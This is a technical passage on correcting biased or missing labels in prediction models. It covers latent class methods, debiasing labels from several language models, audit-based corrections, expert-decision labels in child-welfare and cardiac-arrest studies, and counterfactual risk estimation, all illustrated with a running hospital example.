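The simplest response is to choose proxies that work in different ways. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* gives the example of detecting a tumour by physical examination, by ultrasound and by examining tissue under a microscope. For the hospital, a questionnaire adds more information than another measure from its billing system would.

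Researchers who know which proxies share errors can add that dependence to the model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this with covariance terms for two antibody tests that measure the same biological process. A latent trait model instead assumes that each person has a hidden characteristic, such as disease severity, that affects several tests. Both approaches add unknowns, but three proxies in one population provide only enough equations for the independence model. A third population can provide extra equations. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* used two COVID-19 tests in three populations, which gives nine equations for the independence model's seven unknowns.

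A model can give biased estimates even when it correctly specifies which tests depend on each other. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested models with an interaction term for each dependent pair of tests. With the correct pairs, these models were usually much less biased than the independence model. But in one setting based on childhood tuberculosis, with 2,000 simulated children, even the model that had generated the data overestimated the sensitivity of one test by 7 percentage points on average.

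They also tried including every possible pair, with prior distributions that shrink small interactions towards zero. When tests shared errors only among diseased people, this worked about as well as knowing the right pairs. When tests also shared errors among healthy people, only 78% of the fits converged, and the estimates were considerably more biased than with the correct pairs. The hospital's costs and emergency visits could well share errors in both groups, since people who live nearby may use more care whether or not they have a crisis.

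Another option is to drop the independence assumption and accept a range of answers. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows any dependence between the errors of different language models and calculates bounds on the quantity of interest. These bounds require outside evidence that each model's accuracy is above some minimum.

### Labels from several language models

Language models make it easy to label the same text many times, but the labels may not be independent. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* points out that models share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures. Asking one model repeatedly does not solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) develops a latent class model for correlated judgments by the same language model. On one benchmark, the smallest language model it tested accepted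 88% of correct answers and 79% of wrong ones, so each judgment carried little information.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* weakens the independence assumption. Its method, DMM, requires at least three labels that are independent given the truth and the recorded features of each case. For texts, these features can include length, language and embeddings. The method allows two language models to both make more mistakes on long texts, for example, if the recorded features account for the mistakes they share. It also allows error rates to differ between models and between texts.

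DMM first estimates the error rates, as latent class analysis does. It then converts each label L into

M = (L − α)/(1 − α − β).

This is the inversion formula from the previous section, applied to a single proxy label. With an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.3, M is 1.5 for a positive proxy label and −0.17 for a negative one. These values are not valid probabilities for a single case, but they average exactly 1 among cases whose true label is positive and 0 among cases whose true label is negative.

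Any error in the estimated rates would pass directly into M, so DMM combines three labels:

H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.

H has the right average too, and small errors in the rates largely cancel. For example, if each M averaged 1.1 among true positives, H would average 0.968. The researcher then uses H in place of the true label in a regression or other analysis.

The first test of DMM used simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements to estimate how the tone of advertising differed between Facebook and television. The true coefficient was 1.314. A majority vote of the three best labels gave a bias of 0.186, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 1.8% of simulations. A majority vote of 15 labels still gave a bias of 0.085. DMM's bias was 0.002, and its intervals contained the true value in 94.8% of simulations. The simulation generated independent errors, as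 DMM assumes, so these results show how well DMM works when its assumption holds.

The second test is more informative because it used real labels from language models. It used 1,412 online complaints in China to estimate whether officials were less likely to report complaints to their superiors when those complaints accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. With expert labels for every complaint, the coefficient was −1.04. Estimates based on one language model's labels at a time ranged from −1.87 to −0.39, while DMM gave −0.84. Over 500 resamples, DMM's 95% intervals contained the expert-based estimate 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for the single models.

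DMM was a large improvement, but its intervals were still too narrow, which may be because the labels shared errors. The paper advises choosing labels from different model families, yet two of the three labels came from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It also describes a version of DMM that allows any dependence within a group of labels, but this version requires three independent groups.

A hospital that uses DMM to fit a logistic regression of crises on patients' records also gets a simple risk model. However, the theory guarantees the accuracy of the coefficients, not of each patient's predicted risk.

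### Using proxies that avoid the bias

Latent class analysis treats all its proxies alike, whereas *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* relies on additional proxies that the bias does not affect. Its main example is official data on disaster losses, where reported damage depends partly on a county's capacity to record it. The additional proxies are sensor readings, which reflect the damage but not that capacity.

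The method works in two stages, each using a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden factors. The first stage learns a factor for true severity from the proxies. The second learns a bias factor from the part of the recorded outcome that the first leaves unexplained. The method then matches cases with high bias scores to cases of similar severity with low scores, and estimates the size of the bias as the average difference in their recorded outcomes.

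With this method, the hospital could compare the costs of patients with equally abnormal laboratory values. The method would address the main failure in the latent class example, because it doesn't need costs and emergency visits to have independent errors. But it makes other strong assumptions. The basic model assumes that bias changes the outcome by a fixed amount in some cases and is absent in the rest. If costs understate everyone's need, there are no unbiased patients for comparison. The bias score also doesn't show which end of the scale is biased, so the developer needs outside knowledge of whether the bias raises or lowers the record. And the paper's proof that the bias can be identified assumes that the hardest part, recovering the two hidden factors, has already been done by the networks.

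### Correcting with a small sample of true labels

A hospital that can establish the truth for some patients doesn't need to model the errors at all. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning use a large set of imperfect labels and a smaller sample with true ones. In the simplest case, the estimated crisis rate is

(average of Y over all patients) + (average of Y* − Y over audited patients).

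Suppose the hospital has cost labels for a very large number of patients like the 1,000, and doctors audit 100 of them at random. Of all patients, 28% have high costs. An average audit would find 30 crises and 28 patients with high costs, so the correction adds 2 percentage points and the estimate is 30%. Its standard error is about 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the audit alone. A better cost label would reduce the standard error more, but the estimate is unbiased even with this poor one, whether or not the label's errors depend on distance, income or anything else.

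These methods require every patient to have a known, nonzero chance of being audited. The chances can differ between patients, and design-based supervised learning then divides each audited patient's correction by that patient's chance. In the study of Chinese complaints, this method used expert labels for 500 randomly chosen complaints, and its intervals contained the benchmark 98% of the time, compared with 86% for DMM. A researcher can also combine the two methods by using DMM's result as the initial estimate and correcting it with the true labels. The combination stays valid even if the language models share errors.

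The methods can fail if the audited patients differ from the rest, for example when a review queue contains too many flagged cases (*proxymate*). Reweighting can help, but a hospital that audits only patients who visit it can't learn about those who never do. *proxymate* also proves that prediction-powered inference increases the expected error when the proxy is already adequate, because the correction adds sampling noise.

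The relationship between the proxy and the truth can also change. In *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) propose comparing proxy-based and true estimates from earlier periods or experiments, subtracting the average difference from the new proxy-based estimate, and widening its interval according to how much the difference varied. This assumes that the new bias resembles past ones, so a hospital would need to have done several audits already.

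Most of these corrections estimate quantities for a population. The hospital would learn that about 30% of its patients will have a crisis, but not which ones. The same approach can estimate the coefficients of a regression that predicts each patient's risk, but 100 audited patients would be enough only for a very simple model. The audited patients may be more useful for checking a model the hospital already has. The hospital can calculate the model's average error against the cost label for all patients. For each audited patient, it can then subtract the model's error against costs from its error against crises, and add the average of these differences to the first figure. The result estimates how well the model predicts crises, even if its developers trained it only on costs.

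## When should expert decisions replace recorded outcomes as labels?

An audit requires paying doctors to judge past cases again, but the hospital's files already contain one judgment of every case, the doctor's decision whether to enrol the patient. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses such decisions as labels for cases on which experts appear to agree. It keeps the recorded outcome for the rest, because experts who face hard judgments are often uncertain and sometimes wrong.

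### Constructing the label

If several doctors had judged each patient, the hospital could count how often they agreed. Most organisations record only one expert's decision per case, so the method estimates agreement indirectly:

1. Train a model to predict the past decision D from the record X. Check that its probabilities are calibrated, so that doctors really did enrol about 95% of the patients to whom it gives a 95% chance.
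2. Select the patients for whom the model gives the doctor's actual decision a probability above 1 − δ. De-Arteaga and colleagues set δ at 0.05.
3. Drop any patient whose prediction depends on only one or a few doctors.
4. Label the remaining selected patients with D and everyone else with Y, then train the prediction model on these combined labels.

A patient whose doctor broke with the usual pattern keeps the outcome label, because the model gave that doctor's decision a low probability.

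The third step is necessary because doctors don't see random patients. If one doctor works every night shift and never enrols anybody, the model may be almost certain that night patients get turned down, although no other doctor has judged them. De-Arteaga and colleagues look for this with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if part of the training data counted slightly more. The influence of doctor h on the prediction for a patient with record x is

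I_h(x) = −(1/n_h) ∇P(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ G_h.

n_h is the number of patients the doctor judged, and G_h is the sum of the training-loss gradients for those patients, which gives the direction in which they pull the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ converts the pull into a shift in the parameters, and ∇P(x) converts that shift into a change in the predicted probability. This calculation avoids retraining the model once per doctor. It requires a smooth loss, so it works for logistic regression and neural networks but not directly for decision trees. The final prediction model can still be of any kind.

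Three quantities summarise the doctors' influence on each patient's prediction. The first is the average rank of the doctors, from most to least influential, weighted by the size of their influence. It is 1 if one doctor has all the influence and 10.5 if 20 doctors have equal influence. The second is the share of influence that pushes towards the predicted decision, and the third is the largest single influence. The patient stays in the selected set if the first two are both high enough, or if the third is negligible.

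The last of these conditions is not enough when only one doctor has judged a given kind of patient. Suppose the model fits a separate enrolment rate for night patients, all of whom saw the same doctor. Giving that doctor's cases more weight doesn't change the rate, because it is based only on that doctor's decisions. The other doctors don't affect it either, so every influence is zero, which the method would count as agreement. A hospital should therefore also check how many doctors have judged each kind of patient.

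### When a decision is the better label

Call the selected set A. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that using decisions as labels in A does not increase the expected share of wrong labels if

P(D = Y* | A) ≥ P(Y = Y* | A).

Expert decisions within A must match the target at least as often as the proxy does. Labels outside A stay the same, so they don't affect the comparison.

Suppose the hospital adds to its 1,000 patients another 100 who have advanced heart failure and live far away. Of these 100, 90 will have a crisis, but the cost label misses most of them (β = 0.8, α = 0.1). Suppose also that every doctor enrols the patients with heart failure or severe records and turns down those with mild records.

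| | Heart failure, far away | Severe record | Mild record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 | 600 |
| Doctors' decision | Enrol | Enrol | Turn down |
| Wrong labels, using cost | 73 | 88 | 72 |
| Wrong labels, using decisions | 10 | 160 | 60 |
| True risk of a crisis | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Risk learned from cost | 19% | 46% | 16% |
| Risk learned from decisions | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The method works as intended for patients with heart failure, but it makes more labels wrong for patients with severe records, even though the doctors agree just as completely about them. The doctors may be right to enrol these patients, whose risk is above 50%. But a doctor has to decide yes or no even when the outcome is uncertain, and using that decision as a label treats a 60% risk as a certainty.

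The mild records meet the theorem's condition, since the number of wrong labels falls from 72 to 60, yet the learned risk goes from 6 percentage points too high to 10 points too low. Fewer wrong labels therefore do not guarantee a better estimate of risk. Gains in one group can also hide losses in another. Over all 1,100 patients, decisions give 230 wrong labels and costs give 233, so the condition holds overall but fails for severe records. De-Arteaga and colleagues state their conclusion for each kind of record, so the condition would have to hold for each kind.

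Unlike the cost model, a model trained on these decisions would still enrol the right groups at a 50% threshold. The method therefore works better for targets that experts can judge from what they know, such as "needs extra care now", than for the probability of an event next year.

A model of expert decisions also can't use knowledge that the record doesn't reflect. The doctor who correctly predicted every crisis among 100 distant patients relied on facts missing from their nearly identical records. A model of that doctor's decisions would give each patient a 40% chance of enrolment, so none would enter the selected set and all would keep their misleading cost labels.

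### Agreement and correctness

The hospital can estimate whether its doctors agree by using a calibrated model to predict enrolment. If the model gives every patient in some set at least a 95% chance of enrolment, then doctors enrolled about 95% or more of that set, even if the model is crude. A crude model will miss some agreement, so De-Arteaga and colleagues never treat a low probability as evidence that experts disagree. The 95% figure applies to the set as a whole, and doctors may agree less about some patients in it. For example, the total would still be 95% if doctors always enrolled nine-tenths of the patients and enrolled the other tenth only half the time.

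The same data can't show that the doctors are right, because doctors who share a prejudice or a mistaken belief produce the same records as doctors who share knowledge. Comparing their decisions with the recorded outcomes can't show it either, since the decisions are used because those outcomes are doubtful. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that the assumption that the doctors are right has to come from knowledge of the field.

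Requiring near-certainty keeps weaker biases out of the labels. If doctors turn down 80% of the women who need care, the model's predictions for these women generally won't reach 95%, so their outcome labels remain. A bias gets into the labels when nearly every doctor acts on it nearly every time. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the new labels change the rate at which the model selects each group, as a warning sign of bias. A large change doesn't prove bias, because correcting a biased proxy should also change who gets selected, as relabelling did in the care-management audit.

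### Cases with no recorded outcome

Selective labels are harder to correct for when experts agree. Suppose a hospital learns whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders a test. The usual correction weights tested patients to represent similar untested ones. This requires positivity, the assumption that every kind of patient had some chance of being tested. If no doctor ever tests a certain kind of patient, no tested patient can represent that kind, and a model trained on test results has to extrapolate.

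Positivity fails here because the doctors agree not to test these patients. De-Arteaga and colleagues use that agreement to fill in the missing labels, in effect recording that these patients don't have the disease. The hospital can still apply weights to the kinds of patient whom doctors sometimes test. The new labels are most useful for the patients whom doctors never test, but they are also hardest to check for those patients, because none of them has a test result that could prove the doctors wrong.

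De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the method neither fixes nor worsens confounding, compared with training on outcomes alone. If doctors act on something unrecorded, such as how breathless a patient looks, no model can predict their decisions from the record with near-certainty. Most of the affected patients therefore fall outside the selected set and keep their outcome labels, along with any bias that the unrecorded factor caused. Inside the set, unrecorded facts can have changed only a few decisions. The conclusion is reasonable for the labels, but a single model fits all of them, so new labels for some patients can still shift its predictions for others.

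The 2023 classification by Guerdan and colleagues lists the method's measurement model as F_m[X, D, Y] and its assumption as "expert consistency". However, a hospital estimates consistency rather than assuming it, and must assume that consistent experts are right. The measurement model also requires the identity of the expert who made each decision, which is not among the framework's inputs.

The entry lists the method as addressing measurement error and selection bias, but the method does so only within the selected set. The entry also omits intervention effects, which the method may help address. For example, if doctors consistently gave priority to asthmatics with pneumonia, the combined label would record that priority instead of the good outcome it produced.

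### Simulated emergency patients

De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested the method with public records from an emergency department. The models used patients' vital signs on arrival. The proxy was hospital admission, while the target also covered patients who were over 65 or in severe pain. The researchers used the real records to simulate both outcomes and the decisions of 20 triage experts. These simulated experts judged most patients very accurately but did badly with younger patients who needed admission and weren't in severe pain. In other versions of the simulation, the experts were biased against women.

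The table gives each model's AUC against the target. The deferral model is the one by Madras and colleagues.

| Simulated experts | Outcome labels | Decision labels | Deferral model | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on the hard cases | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Usually wrong on the hard cases | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Half of them turn down all women | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
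| All turn down 80% of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| One sees 95% of women and turns them all down | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All turn down all women | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The second row is the most striking, because the experts' decisions improved the combined labels even though a model trained on those decisions alone did worse than chance. The method ignored the hard cases, where decisions were unpredictable, and learned from the others. Three more versions, in which some experts were better than others at the hard cases, also gave 0.86. The deferral model's lower score is expected, because it is designed to predict the recorded outcome.

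In the last row, every expert has the same bias and always acts on it, so the method treats the bias as knowledge. The model's selection rate for women fell by 59 percentage points relative to the rate for men, compared with 10 to 21 points in the three other biased versions. A fall of 59 points should have made a developer ask why, although a developer would have learned little from a fall of 20.

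The version with one dominant expert shows why the influence check matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues varied the minimum share of influence that had to point towards the predicted decision. The AUC was 0.80 when the minimum was 20%. At 10%, the method accepted the lone expert's decisions and the AUC fell to 0.60.

They then repeated the tests with admissions recorded only for patients the experts had prioritised. With unbiased experts, combined labels still scored 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.78 for outcome labels and 0.47 to 0.60 for the deferral model. They also tried a hybrid that trains separate models of decisions and outcomes and chooses between them for each new patient. With all outcomes available and unbiased experts, the hybrid did about as well as outcome labels alone.

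Except in the last row, the simulations assume that experts who agree are mostly right. They show that the method can extract such knowledge when it exists, but not whether real experts have it.

### The child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania records about 15,000 calls a year to its child-maltreatment hotline. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which sends a social worker to the home. To help them decide, a model predicts whether the child will later go into out-of-home care. The county chose this outcome because it is severe and depends less than others on one person's judgment. But many children at risk don't need to leave home, since support for the family can make them safer. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that workers who come to rely on the score could overlook these children. Families might also see the agency as one that investigates mainly to separate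 them.

The researchers used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced the model. They included only the first call about each child. The record contained more than 800 variables, including families' past contact with welfare services and the county prison. The proxy was placement outside the home within two years of the call. The researchers kept two other outcomes out of the models' training data and used them for evaluation: whether the social worker found the allegations substantiated, and whether the family was offered services.

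All three outcomes exist only for calls that workers screened in. The researchers therefore ranked the screened-in calls by each model's score and measured the share of top-ranked calls that had each outcome. They considered the top 25% to 35% most relevant in practice because the county can investigate about 40% of calls, and workers screen in many of those based on the call alone.

The model trained on workers' decisions was much better than the placement model at finding cases with substantiated allegations or services, and much worse at finding placements. Workers were apparently responding to risks that the placement label misses. The model trained on combined labels was considerably better than the placement model on substantiation and services, and about as good at finding placements. The deferral model matched the combined-label model on placements but did significantly worse on the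 other two outcomes. The combined-label model also did better than the hybrid.

Logistic regression gave similar results to neural networks for every method except deferral, which is useful because agencies often prefer simpler models. Looser thresholds for agreement, which included more of the workers' decisions, made results better for substantiation and services but somewhat worse for placement. Stricter thresholds had the opposite effect.

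De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether the combined labels would pass on racial stereotypes. At least one Black child was involved in 40.5% of all calls. Among the 25% of calls with the highest scores, the figure was 48.8% for the placement model, 50.0% for combined labels and 51.9% for the model of workers' decisions. Among screened-in calls, combined labels gave a slightly lower figure than the placement model (50.9% against 52.4%). The researchers take these results as a preliminary sign that their labels would neither increase nor reduce racial bias. The comparison can't detect a bias that affects both placements and call workers.

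The hotline study is good evidence that the placement label leaves out risks that workers notice, but weaker evidence that workers are right when they agree. The social workers who substantiate allegations belong to the same system as the call workers and may share their assumptions about families. Combined labels are supposed to be especially useful for calls that workers consistently screened out, but the study couldn't test the labels on those calls because they have no outcomes.

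### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Better record-keeping might fill some of the hotline's gaps, but some outcomes can't be known. When a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest and doctors see no chance of recovery, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support. The patient dies, and nobody can find out whether they would have woken up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) introduces the term "label indeterminacy" for cases where some labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them involves unverifiable assumptions or arbitrary choices.

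Most research on comatose patients after cardiac arrest counts a death after withdrawal of life support as a poor outcome, which in effect uses the doctors' decision as the label. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 specialists from several countries to find out how far other experts would support those decisions (*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*). At the hospital they studied, 1,431 of 2,391 comatose patients had uncertain outcomes. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, and unrecorded limits on their treatment may have contributed.

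Groups of three or four specialists reviewed each case by video, using brain scans and electrical recordings, and could ask for more information. Each specialist then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The reviews took 1,032 hours of experts' time.

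In 36.2% of cases, all the specialists put the chance of recovery at 1% or less, a threshold that clinicians regard as important. All of them put it higher in 15.9% of cases, and they split across the threshold in the remaining 47.9%. A decision to withdraw life support is therefore poor evidence that experts would agree. Researchers could also use these ratings to test De-Arteaga and colleagues' method directly, by checking whether specialists agree about the patients for whom a model predicts withdrawal with near-certainty.

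Elmer and colleagues checked the specialists' reliability by having them review 34 cases again at least a year later, and the typical change was zero categories. They also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, with the outcome concealed, and no specialist put any of these patients' chances of recovery at 25% or below. The specialists can clearly recognise a good prognosis, but the labels depend more on whether they can recognise a hopeless one. No outcomes exist to test that. The specialists knew that the patients with uncertain outcomes had died. They had also trained in hospitals where a pessimistic prognosis often leads to withdrawal of life support and then to death, which makes the prognosis appear correct. Their agreement could partly reflect this shared experience.

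### Ten ways to fill in the missing labels

Schoeffer and colleagues used data from the same research programme to measure how much the choice of label matters. Their sample had 1,026 patients with known outcomes and 1,650 who died after withdrawal of life support. Of the 1,650, 1,428 had estimates from three specialists. They trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the missing labels. The last column of the table gives the share of the withdrawal patients for whom each model predicts a chance of recovery of 1% or less.

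| Label for patients who died after withdrawal | Main assumption | Predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| None (train on known outcomes only) | Patients with known outcomes represent the rest | 30.1% |
| None, but weight known patients by one over their chance of having a known outcome | Positivity and no confounding | 31.0% |
| No recovery | Every withdrawal was correct | 52.0% |
| Outcome of the most similar known patient | The measure of similarity captures what matters | 23.4% |
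| All three expert estimates, separately | Each estimate deserves equal weight | 6.7% |
| Average expert estimate | An average of conflicting views is meaningful | 6.9% |
| Highest expert estimate | The most optimistic expert is right | 0.6% |
| Highest estimate, if all experts are on the same side of 1% | Experts who agree are right | 10.9% |
| Highest estimate, if all experts say 1% or less | Experts who agree are right | 43.9% |
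| As in the previous row, with weighting | Experts who agree are right | 42.7% |

For patients with known outcomes, the ten models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927. A hospital making this usual comparison would have had no reason to prefer any of them. Yet 323 of the withdrawal patients, or 19.6%, had a predicted chance of 1% or less from one model and more than 10% from another. The models also ranked patients differently, with 74 patients in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's. For one patient, the model trained on the highest expert estimates predicted a chance above 70%, while the model that copied the most similar patient's outcome predicted less than 5%.

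Part of the spread in the last column probably comes from how Schoeffer and colleagues coded the answers. They converted each category to its upper limit, so "trivial chance" became exactly 1%, and a single more optimistic answer was enough to raise the average above the threshold. The gap between predictions of 1% and 10% is harder to explain this way.

The three rows that rely on agreement are closest to De-Arteaga and colleagues' method. Using agreement in both directions puts 10.9% of patients at or below the threshold, while using only agreement that a case is nearly hopeless puts 43.9% there. De-Arteaga and colleagues allow the same choice, and suggest using only positive decisions if the proxy misses true cases but produces no false ones. The choice could affect whether patients on life support continue to be treated, and outcomes from the known patients provide no basis for making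 it.

### What the expert estimates added

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the specialists' estimates to evaluate models as well as to train them. For the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, it scored each model by the AUC and the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. For the 1,429 patients with uncertain outcomes, it used the average distance between the model's prediction and the specialists' average estimate.

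They repeated the ten labelling strategies with other types of model and added a neural network whose training loss is

L = L_known + λ L_experts.

L_known measures error on known outcomes and can give extra weight to patients who didn't recover. L_experts is the average squared distance from the experts' estimates for uncertain patients. A larger λ brings predictions closer to the experts' estimates. The table includes XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Lower numbers are better in the table's last two columns.

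| Model | AUC, known patients | Brier score, known patients | Distance from experts, uncertain patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost, uncertain patients labelled "no recovery" | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
| XGBoost, average expert estimate | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
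| Neural network, strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

Models trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts' estimates by about 40 percentage points on average, because they gave patients with uncertain outcomes much higher chances of recovery. This difference was not visible in the known outcomes or in the AUC, since the AUC barely changed between models.

The experts' estimates are less clearly useful for training. Shen and colleagues tested three types of standard model, including XGBoost. All three came closer to the experts' estimates when trained as if no uncertain patient would have recovered, which requires no expert estimates, than when trained on the experts' averages. Most of the experts' estimates were very low, so a model can get close to them by predicting low numbers for everyone. The neural network with a strong weight on experts did roughly that.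 It also gave low chances to patients who were known to have recovered, and it lost most of the difference between patients whom the experts considered hopeless and those to whom they all gave some chance. With a moderate weight, the network kept more of that difference.

Even the moderate version predicted the known outcomes slightly less well than a constant would. Of the known patients, 68% recovered, so predicting 68% for everybody would give a Brier score of 0.218, compared with the model's 0.230 (lower is better). Shen and colleagues present this as a trade-off that each hospital has to settle according to how harmful each kind of error is. Part of the trade-off may come from the models' inputs. The models used only nine clinical variables, while the experts saw scans, electrical recordings and the rest of the file. If two patients look the same on the nine variables but only one has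 a scan showing severe brain damage, no model restricted to those variables can match both the known outcomes and the experts. The experts may also be too pessimistic, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that such a system could report how experts judged similar patients and whether they agreed, instead of predicting a patient's chance of recovery. Those judgments are on record, so developers could test the system's output against them. A doctor would also see when a prognosis looks confident but specialists disagree about similar patients.

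## How do methods predict outcomes under a decision that was not taken?

Counterfactual prediction estimates the risk under one particular decision by comparing similar patients who received different decisions. For example, doctors enrol some patients in a care programme and turn down others with similar records. The outcomes of those they turned down can indicate what would have happened to the enrolled patients without the programme. Most decisions vary in this way, but when doctors make the same decision about every patient of some kind, there are no records of what would have happened under a different one.

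### Why recorded outcomes understate risk

Suppose the hospital with 1,000 patients now records every crisis, so there is no label error. Its doctors enrolled 300 of the 400 patients with severe records and none of the 600 with mild ones. Enrolment cut a severe patient's risk from 60% to 20%.

| | Severe, enrolled | Severe, not enrolled | Mild, not enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 100 | 600 |
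| Recorded crises | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Crises if nobody had enrolled | 180 | 60 | 60 |

A model trained on these records would predict a 30% risk of crisis for severe patients, because 120 of the 400 had one. This forecast is correct as long as doctors keep enrolling three-quarters of such patients. But a doctor deciding whether to enrol someone needs the risk without enrolment, which is 60%. If the hospital used the model to enrol only patients with a risk of at least 50%, it would stop enrolling anyone, and the expected number of crises among severe patients would double to 240. Enrolling all 400 would reduce the expected number to 80.

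The recorded risk is an average over the two decisions, 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%, which is 30 percentage points below the 60% risk without enrolment. This error equals the share of patients enrolled times the benefit of enrolment (0.75 × 40 points), so it is largest for patients whom doctors usually enrol and whom the programme helps most. Testing on held-out patients would not reveal it, because the same doctors made decisions about them too. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) similarly argues that models that forecast the course of a disease can be accurate under the care patients received and still fail to predict what a different treatment would do.

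### What the comparison assumes

The hospital can get the right answer from the 100 severe patients whom doctors did not enrol, since 60 of them had a crisis. The general argument has two steps:

E[Y*₀ | X] = E[Y*₀ | X, D = 0] = E[Y* | X, D = 0].

The left side is the risk without enrolment for everyone with a given record. The right side is the crisis rate among those with that record who were not enrolled, which the hospital can count. The first step requires ignorability and the second requires consistency. Positivity ensures that there are such patients to count. Guerdan and colleagues call these three conditions the causal identifiability conditions in their classification.

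*Ignorability* means that past decisions are independent of potential outcomes given the record. If doctors gave priority to patients who looked breathless, and the record leaves this out, the 100 they turned down would be healthier than the 300 they enrolled, and the estimate would be too low. The hospital cannot tell from its data whether this happened. Recording more facts usually helps, but Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, warn that adding the wrong covariate can violate ignorability. This can happen with a "collider", a common effect of other factors, so choosing covariates requires knowledge of the field.

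*Consistency* means that the recorded outcome of a patient who was not enrolled is that patient's outcome without enrolment. It fails if one patient's enrolment affects another's health, for example because the programme takes nurses away from ordinary wards. It also fails if one recorded decision covers several different treatments. Boyer and colleagues consider the second problem particularly likely in electronic health records, which collect information on treatment passively.

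*Positivity* means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the decision in question. No mild patient was enrolled, so the mild records meet this condition for the risk without enrolment but not for the risk with it. Guerdan and colleagues think positivity is often reasonable in decision support, because organisations normally handle clear-cut cases through a separate procedure. Boyer and colleagues expect violations to be common, because people often assemble prediction datasets without regard to who was eligible for treatment. A hospital can at least look for kinds of patient whom its doctors always or never enrolled.

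### Regression, weighting and a combination

Outcome regression trains a model on the patients who were not enrolled and applies it to everyone. Write μ₀(X) for its prediction. The average risk without enrolment is then

(1/n) Σ μ₀(Xᵢ),

which is (400 × 60% + 600 × 10%)/1,000 = 30%.

Inverse weighting models the decision instead of the outcome. It estimates the propensity score e(X), the probability that doctors enrol a patient with record X, and calculates

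(1/n) Σ (1 − Dᵢ) Y*ᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ)),

where D is 1 for enrolled patients and 0 for the rest. Doctors turned down a quarter of the severe patients, so each of those 100 counts as four and their 60 crises count as 240. They turned down all the mild patients, so each of those counts once. The estimate is (240 + 60)/1,000 = 30%. Without weights, the crisis rate among the 700 patients who were not enrolled is only 17%, because most of them have mild records.

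To predict individual risks, a developer can apply the same weights to the training loss, but a few patients can then dominate the result. If doctors turned down only one severe patient in 100, that patient would count 100 times.

The doubly robust estimator combines both approaches:

(1/n) Σ [μ₀(Xᵢ) + (1 − Dᵢ)(Y*ᵢ − μ₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ))].

The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression's predictions and corrects them by the weighted errors among patients who were not enrolled. It needs only the regression or the weights to be right, because a correct regression's errors average zero whatever the weights, and correct weights make the correction remove the regression's mistake. The table shows what happens when the hospital gets the regression, the weights or both wrong for severe records. The true average is 30%.

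| Regression's risk for severe records | Weight per severe patient not enrolled | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 4 (correct) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 4 (correct) | 22% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% (correct) | 2 | 30% | 18% | 30% |
| 40% | 2 | 22% | 18% | 26% |

Doubly robust estimation protects against a badly fitted model but not against a failure of ignorability. If ignorability fails, the estimate will still be wrong even if both models fit the data perfectly.

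### How the usual test picks the wrong model

A hospital that trains the right model may still reject it if it tests the model on recorded outcomes. Consider a rule that selects every patient with a severe record. Its apparent performance depends on the outcomes used to test it:

| Outcomes used for the test | Selected patients who have a crisis | Crises among selected patients, as a share of all crises | Patients without a crisis whom the rule selects |
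|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, all patients | 30% | 67% | 34% |
| Recorded outcomes, patients not enrolled | 60% | 50% | 7% |
| Outcomes without enrolment, all patients | 60% | 80% | 23% |

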